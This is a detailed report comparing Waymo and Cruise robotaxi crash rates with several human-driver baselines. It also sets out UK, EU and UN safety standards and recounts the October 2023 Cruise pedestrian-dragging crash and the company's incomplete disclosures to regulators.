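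A weakness of both methods is that the companies write the accounts. Jang found that the model labeled 20 of 112 airbag crashes as not reportable, and none of those 20 accounts mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this particular problem by also checking the reports' separate airbag field. The model's labels also tended to follow the operator's framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model labeled only 7 of them that way.

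### Chance, and why Austin says little

Even if Waymo's cars never changed, the number of crashes in 50 million miles would vary by chance. Statisticians usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. For 64 crashes, the ends of a 95% interval are roughly the measured rate divided and multiplied by e^(1.96/√64), or 1.28. By coincidence, the measured rate is also 1.28 crashes per million miles. Waymo's true rate is therefore likely to be between 1.00 and 1.64 crashes per million miles, or 60% to 75% below the human rate, the same interval that Teoh and colleagues published. The human rate is based on 900,000 crashes, so chance adds almost no uncertainty to it. The interval doesn't account for errors in coding or in the mileage data.

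The intervals are much wider for single cities. Those below are calculated from the study's counts with an exact version of the same method, which works better for small numbers.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
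| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

Average human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over Waymo's 555,000 miles in Austin, and Waymo had two. One fewer crash would have put its rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above, so the Austin data can't show whether the car is very safe or dangerous.

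The mix of cities where Waymo drove barely changes the overall figure, even though human crash rates differ a lot between them. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the expected number of crashes from 203 to 192, and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

The small number of crashes also limits what the study can establish about each type. Waymo's rates were clearly lower than human drivers' for single-vehicle crashes (85% lower) and for side-on and angled collisions (61% lower). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, but that figure is based on two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, 40% less often than they hit other people's cars, a difference that chance could only just explain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes.

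Jang's results support the pattern for rear-end crashes without relying on mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars from all companies hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. The analysis used the recorded points of contact instead of the companies' descriptions of the crashes.

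### Waymo's own figures

Waymo regularly updates its own comparison on its safety page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. Waymo reports that, compared with average human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had 58).

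Data from more miles resolves some of the earlier puzzles. In Austin, after 21 million miles, Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline. It had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. Rear-end crashes improved least, with 88 causing injuries against an expected 169. They now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, which makes sense if most of them are other drivers hitting Waymo's cars, since careful driving can only partly prevent that.

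The 68% figure from IIHS covers every crash serious enough to report to the police, while Waymo's headline figures, including the 82%, cover only crashes that injured someone or deployed an airbag. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's. But the crash rates Waymo reports are about two and a half times those from IIHS, for both its cars and human drivers. IIHS reports 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 1.51 for human drivers, while Waymo reports 0.67 and 3.77.

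One reason is that IIHS and Waymo correct for unreported crashes in opposite ways. IIHS removes robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Waymo keeps all its crashes with an alleged injury and adds an estimate of the human drivers' crashes missing from police records. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. Its airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use the correction, and they show reductions at least as large.

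The other main reason is location, as the two sets of human injury-crash rates show:

| Area | Human rate, IIHS | IIHS rate ÷ 0.68 | Human rate, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly the whole gap between the two baselines in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but very little of it in San Francisco. For San Francisco, IIHS used the entire urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city. Waymo uses local data and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. The periods and vehicle types also differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

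In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on which streets the baseline covers. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there, which is 90% below Waymo's own human baseline and 64% below the corrected IIHS one. Waymo's baseline is better for judging whether a robotaxi is safer than a person driving down the same street. Teoh and colleagues accept that the areas don't match, and chose urban areas partly because they are easy to define and the government publishes mileage for them. Their baseline is cruder, but Waymo had less influence over it. Waymo publishes the data behind its weighting, so others can check it.

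### Roads, speed and empty cars

Both comparisons leave out freeways. About 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas happened on freeways, so including those crashes without the matching miles would have overstated the human crash rate. Neither result therefore applies to freeway driving, which Waymo has since begun.

Neither comparison fully corrects for speed. In the IIHS study, 48% of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these areas, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate separate rates. Slow streets probably make crashes less severe, which would make Waymo look safer in the injury comparison, but busy city streets also offer more chances to hit something, which would make it look less safe. Jang did account for speed, lighting and intersections,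 but only when comparing the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes still made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but 31 of Waymo's 64 cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. In Jang's data on the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of driverless-car crashes and 66% of human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Jang notes that this adjustment isn't perfect either, because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times.

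Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell by 82% too, Waymo seems right that empty seats can't explain most of the improvement. An empty car that injures nobody is also a real benefit, as long as the trip was necessary.

Waymo's cars make many of these trips only to reach their next customer. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. If the share is half, each passenger mile takes two miles of driving. At the IIHS rate, that is 2.56 crashes per million passenger miles, only 37% below the rate for someone driving their own car.

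Whether robotaxis reduce total crashes then depends on what passengers would have done without them, which is what a non-deployment baseline describes. If the alternative is either driving a car or something that causes no crashes, such as staying home, then on these figures Waymo reduces crashes only if at least 63% of its passenger miles replace miles that people would have driven. With Waymo's own figure of an 82% reduction in injury crashes, the share is 36%. Waymo argues that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% before crashes rose. But a ride that replaces a bus trip adds to the number of crashes even if overall driving hardly changes.

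### Other human drivers

Both baselines so far use the average driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They still defend the choice because it reflects how people actually drive and anyone can calculate it quickly from public data. Waymo uses it to measure the company's effect on the status quo. The average is a sensible baseline for finding out whether replacing today's drivers helps, but a customer choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional needs to know how the robotaxi compares with that professional.

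For that customer, the obvious baseline is ride-hail drivers. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023 with Uber trips there in 2020. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, only 9% fewer than the 15.5 for Uber's drivers. The result is old and comes from a small sample, and Chen and Shladover didn't think it was enough to decide whether Waymo's cars or Uber's drivers were safer. Both rates are far higher than those from IIHS because they include very minor crashes. Waymo also had to report any contact, while Uber's figures depended partly on what people told the company, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage.

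Another baseline for ride-hail drivers in the same city is about four times as high. It comes from a university study that estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. Cruise, a competitor that later shut down its driverless service, used this baseline when it announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers. Chen and Shladover used Uber's figures instead and found that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. They thought the university study might have counted some crashes twice, and objected that it first identified a lower crash rate with high confidence and then used a higher one for the whole city. Waymo says that no public data on ride-hail drivers are yet good enough for a comparison across different kinds of crash.

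Drivers of newer cars are a stricter baseline than drivers overall, because modern cars can brake automatically and warn drivers about hazards. Waymo's cars are fairly new too, so comparing them with all cars mixes the benefit of the software with the benefit of the vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an older study in which Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tried to separate the two, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all insured drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

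Comparing Waymo with newer cars instead of the average barely changes its percentage reductions in claims, because its claims were already so rare. The rounded figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average. New-car owners may differ from other drivers in age or income, so the technology may not explain all of that difference.

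Waymo's most demanding comparison is with an imaginary driver it calls NIEON, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict ahead. Before release, Waymo uses this model to evaluate how well its software avoids collisions. Its safety page doesn't give a crash-rate reduction against NIEON, because real people drift in and out of this state and nobody records how many miles they drive in it. The page does describe a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation shows what the software might do in crashes that people failed to avoid, but not how often it would cause new ones.

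| Human drivers in the baseline | Period or mileage | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the same urban areas (Teoh and colleagues) | 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| All drivers, weighted to Waymo's streets (Waymo) | 271 million miles, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Uber drivers in San Francisco (Chen and Shladover) | 2022–2023, against Uber in 2020 | 9% fewer crashes of any kind; sample too small |
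| All insured drivers (Swiss Re and Waymo) | 25.3 million miles | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Drivers of 2018–2021 cars (Swiss Re and Waymo) | 25.3 million miles | 90% fewer injury claims |
| Always attentive, unimpaired driver (Waymo) | Simulation | No crash-rate figure on its safety page |

As a rough estimate based on the IIHS result, a careful driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo's cars, including crashes in which someone else hits them from behind. Some people may well manage that. It would be useful to know how many, because British law, for example, uses a careful and competent driver as its standard.

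### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They used a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet is exactly as dangerous as the average. The probability that it drives N miles without a death is e^(−rN), where r is the death rate per mile. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than average, this probability must be no more than 5%, since otherwise a death-free record could too easily be luck. Solving for N gives:

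N = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover roughly 275 million miles. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it covers the same distance in under a year and a half.

Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has a 78% chance of failing this test by killing someone within 275 million miles. A fleet that fails can still pass a test over more miles, but passing shows only that it is probably no worse than average. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the average human rate.

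The answer also depends on the baseline year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022. At that rate, 224 million death-free miles would be enough, because human drivers had become more dangerous.

It depends even more on the place. Waymo doesn't drive on an average American road, and the IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In the four urban areas, excluding freeways, 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. This is twice the national figure, partly because it counts every vehicle involved and not every death, which is also the right way to count a single company's fleet. The required mileages are then:

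| Fatal crashes (or deaths, for the US average) | Miles needed, US average of 1.09 | Miles needed, local streets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The IIHS sample had no deaths, but this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers, since average drivers would have had about a one in three chance of covering 50 million miles without a death.

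Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes since then. In January 2025, a car traveling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed a 27-year-old man. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's 271 million miles cover five areas, and Dallas isn't one of them. Leaving crashes like these out of Waymo's record would bias the comparison, because the human baseline includes stopped cars that other people hit.

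Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. But its page includes fatal crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category, which contains only about three crashes. Waymo therefore had at least one fatal crash in the 271 million miles and, unless some crashes are still waiting for a police report, at most about three. With one, it passes the test against local streets. With two, it was about 15 million miles short in June 2026, a distance it would have driven within a month. With three, it was short by more. Against the US average, it fails in every case. Even with no deaths, it would have been short, though only by 4 million miles.

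The comparison with local streets seems fairer, and on that basis Waymo's cars are probably no more deadly than human drivers there. Stronger but indirect evidence comes from crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's cars had three, where human drivers would have had 58. That difference is far too large to be chance, and a car that rarely injures people seriously will usually kill fewer of them as well. There could be exceptions, because a software fault could affect the whole fleet at once, and a record of ordinary crashes might give no warning of it. The 271 million miles also combine many versions of Waymo's software, so part of the record belongs to versions no longer in use.

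## The careful and competent driver in UK and international rules

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), gives these principles two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. Beating the average human driver, as Waymo's cars apparently do, therefore won't be enough to get a self-driving car onto British roads.

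The careful driver is a human-performance baseline, while the roads as they would be without the vehicle are a non-deployment baseline. A vehicle could meet either baseline and still fail the other.

### Why not the average driver?

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public and industry to choose among three standards. The 89 responses split like this:

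| A self-driving vehicle should be | Responses |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | 22 |
| As safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault | 5 |
| Safer overall than the average driver | 24 |
| Something else, or a variation on these | 38 |

The average came out slightly ahead, but the Commissions saw a problem with it. Britain doesn't accept the deaths that drunk, drowsy and disqualified drivers cause as a normal cost of traffic. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. If a fleet only had to match the average, regulators would accept some crashes of the kind that send human drivers to prison, and there would be no driver to prosecute.

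The Law Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers because they thought that how safe is safe enough was a political question. In January 2022 they recommended that ministers publish a measurable standard that included a comparison with the harm done by human drivers in Great Britain. The government then proposed "competent and careful", arguing that self-driving vehicles should meet the standard of behavior expected of people. British law already uses the phrase to define careless driving. In the consultation that followed, 56% of respondents agreed with the proposal and 39% didn't.

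### The draft principles of 2026

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June after a call for evidence in summer 2025, sets out ministers' draft principles. The Act would let ministers demand more than a careful driver's level of safety, but they proposed that level as a minimum. They argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that going beyond international rules would delay the technology and its benefits.

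Most of the ten principles describe good driving, such as following the Highway Code, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and none contains a number. The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but rejected it because British fleets will for some time be too small to produce meaningful statistics. Local crash records are also patchy, and crash data arrive only after the decision to authorize a vehicle.

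The draft therefore depends on ministers' openly stated assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. This assumption is plausible, but it is also the one that most needs evidence.

It is also unclear how good this driver is. British agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use in the ordinary driving test. For its assessments of lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, a standard that many people who pass a driving test would not meet.

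The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the full regime in the second half of 2027.

### The driver as a calculation

Engineers had already quantified this imaginary driver for a narrower purpose. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car on highways at up to 130 km/h. It has been in force since January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. The regulation, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. A system must avoid every collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For three maneuvers, the regulation uses a simulated driver to determine which collisions meet that standard.

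One of these maneuvers is the cut-in, when a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. Suppose the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the other car 64 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 meters per second. The simulated driver starts to perceive a cut-in once the center of the other car is more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. From then on, the regulation's values give:

| What the simulated driver does | Time | Gap used up |
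|---|---|---|
| Perceives the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Gets ready to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Builds up to full braking (0.774 g) | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | about 2.8 s | about 21 m |

If the gap starts at 22 meters, the simulated driver avoids the crash with a meter to spare, so the crash counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too. If the gap starts at 20 meters, the driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h, and the crash counts as unpreventable. UNECE still expects systems to avoid some of the crashes that count as unpreventable.

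The main text of the regulation has a simpler rule for the same maneuver, which applies from a later moment, when the other car's front tire is 0.3 meters over the lane marking. It uses the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed v. The system must avoid the crash if the other car holds its speed, its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and:

time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

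The rule allows 0.35 seconds to respond and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². At 10 meters per second, that gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 meters. If the gap is smaller, the system must still try to reduce the danger, but the rule does not require it to succeed.

In the example, for each tenth of a second added to the reaction time, the regulation excuses the system from crashes at gaps up to one meter longer. Choosing 0.75 seconds therefore meant choosing the baseline. The regulation doesn't explain where its values come from, though Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some background.

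### How careful is the simulated driver?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the simulated driver with real ones. They took 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving. In each, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. They recreated the events in a simulation, replacing the volunteer's braking with the simulated driver's response. They also tested a second driver model that the regulation offers, which predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the threat.

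Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The driver model in the table above crashed in three of them. In the events where it reacted, it typically braked half a second later than the volunteer, which corresponds to five meters in the cut-in example. The second model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the volunteers and once braked for a car two lanes away.

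Two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers, or worse, than to careful and competent ones. Choosing events in which the human succeeded favors the humans, but only slightly, because just 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The larger limitation is that the sample is small, with only 38 events, all of them cut-ins.

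If these results hold more widely, a system could match the slower model and still have crashes that ordinary people avoid, even though the standard is meant to be stricter than the average. The second model may be too strict. It may brake at a harmless wobble and so happen to avoid a later swerve that no careful person would have seen coming, and a system judged against it would have to outdo careful drivers. The regulation presents both models as guidance, and they cover only cut-ins, a car ahead leaving the lane to reveal an obstacle, and sudden braking by the car in front.

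### A limit per hour and a balance of risk

EU Regulation 2022/1426 is for vehicles that need no driver. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, it covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and automated valet parking. Engineers usually quote its indicative limit as one death per 10 million hours of operation.

Comparing that with road statistics requires assuming a speed. At an average of 50 km/h, ten million hours is 500 million kilometers, so the limit equals 2 deaths per billion kilometers. The US rate for 2022, 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, is about 8.3 per billion kilometers, roughly four times the limit. But a shuttle averaging 20 km/h could cause 5 deaths per billion kilometers and still meet the limit, because it covers less ground in an hour. The limit is also more demanding in some countries than in others. The Law Commissions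 noted that some American states and EU countries have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths.

A limit this low takes a long time to verify. By the same calculation as for US roads, a fleet would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that it complied. At 50 km/h, that is 1.5 billion kilometers, more than three times Waymo's driverless mileage to June 2026.

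In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving used a different baseline, human drivers as they are. It considered approval justifiable only if a system was expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risk. Even a small improvement would meet this condition. British respondents who liked the idea disagreed about the margin. One suggested starting at 5% safer than human drivers and adding another 5% every other year, while the Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties per kilometer from the start.

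### The UN's global rules

International rules have settled on the idealized driver as the baseline. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists one of the two instruments as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and trucks. The draft that the UK government quoted requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

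The global rules don't set a single pass mark for that standard. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft relied on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Much will therefore depend on what each authority accepts as evidence. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, called the rules a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

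### No crash record

Nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, just as nobody keeps them for Waymo's imaginary attentive driver. The Law Commissions suggested an approximation: take the deaths and injuries caused by all human drivers and subtract those caused by drivers who were drunk, drugged, unlicensed or disqualified. To calculate a rate, an analyst must also subtract the miles those drivers drove, and has to guess that number.

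Sometimes the guess hardly matters. Suppose people drive 100 million miles and have 400 crashes, and drunk drivers account for 2 million of the miles and 80 of the crashes. Everyone else has 3.27 crashes per million miles, or 3.20 if the analyst forgets to remove the 2 million miles. Distraction is harder, because people do so much more of it. If distracted drivers account for another 28 million miles and 160 crashes, the rate for the remaining drivers is 2.3 per million miles, but it looks like 1.6 if the analyst leaves all the miles in. (All these numbers are invented.)

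The government's answer is to test behavior first and monitor results later. That seems reasonable for the initial approval because, as the engineering company HORIBA MIRA pointed out to the Commissions, nobody could have compared the accident rates of railways and canals before the railways were running. But the Commissions expected the standard to matter most after deployment, when a regulator has to decide whether a fleet's crashes are bad enough to justify suspending the fleet. The draft principles contain no figure for that decision either.

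### Careful cars on more dangerous roads

Careful and competent driving doesn't guarantee less total harm. As with Waymo's robotaxis, enough extra driving can outweigh a lower crash rate per mile.

Risk can also shift from one group of road users to another. Transport for London told the Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. A fleet that protected its passengers well but was slightly worse around bicycles could hurt many people there. The Commissions expected a standard under which no existing group of road users would face more risk than it does now. The draft principles are weaker because they rule out only a "disproportionate increase" in risk.

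Ministers can reply that the Act's other aim deals with total harm, and that they must report on the fleet's performance every year. To do so, they will have to estimate how safe the roads would have been without self-driving vehicles, and that baseline is likely to change. The government wants 65% fewer deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 2035 than in 2022–2024. If better human-driven cars achieved that with traffic unchanged, a self-driving fleet that did half as much harm per mile as today's drivers would be more dangerous than the cars around it. British insurers anticipated this and suggested comparing self-driving vehicles with people driving cars that have the most advanced driver assistance.

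### The cost of waiting

Several developers and the British motor industry's trade body thought a careful-driver standard could be too strict. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer than average and do a tenth of the driving would save about 10 lives a year. If regulators kept them off the road for five years because they weren't yet as good as a careful driver, about 50 more people would die.

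Some insurers replied that early crashes could put people off the technology, which would lead to more deaths in the long run. That may be true, but it is a prediction about public opinion, and accepting it untested would justify almost any delay.

A better reply is that the objection applies only to systems that are safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Waymo's record suggests that the best systems may already be much safer than the average driver. If so, most of the delay would come from proving that they meet the standard. Weaker competitors could still fall between the two. The Law Commissions raised the option of a standard that rises every five years, which would allow a car only modestly safer than average onto the road early and remove it later if it didn't improve.

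## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and public demands for safety

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. A careful and competent driver might well have hit her too, but would almost certainly not have driven on. Five days before the crash, Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had announced that its cars crashed far less often than human drivers. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

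### What happened at Fifth and Market

The fullest account is in a document that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. It contains a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired, and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

At about 9:29 p.m., a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal and had paused in the left-hand lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the right-hand lane. The driver fled. The Cruise car in the right-hand lane hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had begun to brake only a quarter of a second before impact and was still going almost 19 mph.

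Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman as well. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the car's collision software relied on detected only her raised leg, so the software recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, not to make an emergency stop. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second and then set off for the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabeled on its map. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, and stopped only because the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that they had hit something and would not have continued without looking.

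If the baseline is a human driver in the same position, the collision adds little or no marginal harm, but all the harm from the dragging counts as marginal harm. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the woman's injuries came from each.

### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In meetings with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it. They didn't mention the dragging because they expected officials to see it and ask. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it. At the day's last meeting, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, the video played properly, and the officials immediately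 asked about the car's second movement.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They showed journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence didn't establish any intent to mislead. But in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The admission seems to deserve more weight on the question of intent, because the firm had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but none of the regulators.

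### The crash or the silence?

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, including that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The order on Cruise's testing permit likewise cited both how the car had behaved after hitting a pedestrian and Cruise's failure to tell the DMV about that behavior. Either reason could apparently have supported a suspension by itself. After an earlier crash with a fire truck, the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve the number of cars on the road, InsideEVs reported.

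Most of the other consequences are easier to attribute to either the crash or Cruise's reporting of it. The crash led Cruise to recall 950 cars because of the software fault and to pay the woman roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). The $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA were for incomplete or false reports.

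The crash alone would probably have led to a recall and at least a pause, because any other car in the fleet could have done the same thing. Cruise's silence is probably why the DMV was so angry and why a software update wasn't enough to get the permits back quickly. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound", though Cruise and GM had asked the firm to examine the disclosures, not the safety of the cars.

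Cruise's silence was also a safety problem. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and didn't receive the full video until October 13. Cruise's cars kept driving in California with the same fault until the suspension, three weeks after the crash, and for part of that time the DMV didn't know enough to judge whether they should be on the road.

How much either one contributed to the end of the service is less clear. When GM (2024) withdrew its funding that December, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and didn't mention the crash. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Losing California for a year must have hurt Cruise, but it was losing so much money that it might have closed anyway.

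### The ride-hail comparison

Five days before the crash, Cruise published *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023), which used the baseline that Chen and Shladover later criticized as too high. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech had recorded 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in the city between 2016 and 2018, largely in cars owned by a GM subsidiary. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the Michigan institute UMTRI, explains that they collected new data because national crash and mileage records can't give a suitable crash rate for dense city streets.

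The human rates below come from Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. The last column is a calculation from the other two.

| Type of collision | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise's announced reduction | Cruise collisions this implies, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65% | 23 |
| Driver or car was the primary contributor | 32.45 | 94% | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 74% | 3 |

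Earlier that year, Cruise (2023) had reported 54% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles, using a provisional human rate of about one collision per 20,000 miles. That rate gives 50 collisions per million miles, and 23 is 54% fewer. Cruise described its September announcement as a more precise version of the same statistics, so the improvement from 54% to 65% seems to come entirely from the new human baseline.

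The 94% figure rests on weaker evidence than the others. Cruise investigated its own cars' collisions to decide who had contributed most, but assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of theirs. An outside check would have been useful, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* could only count about 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes, not calculate a rate.

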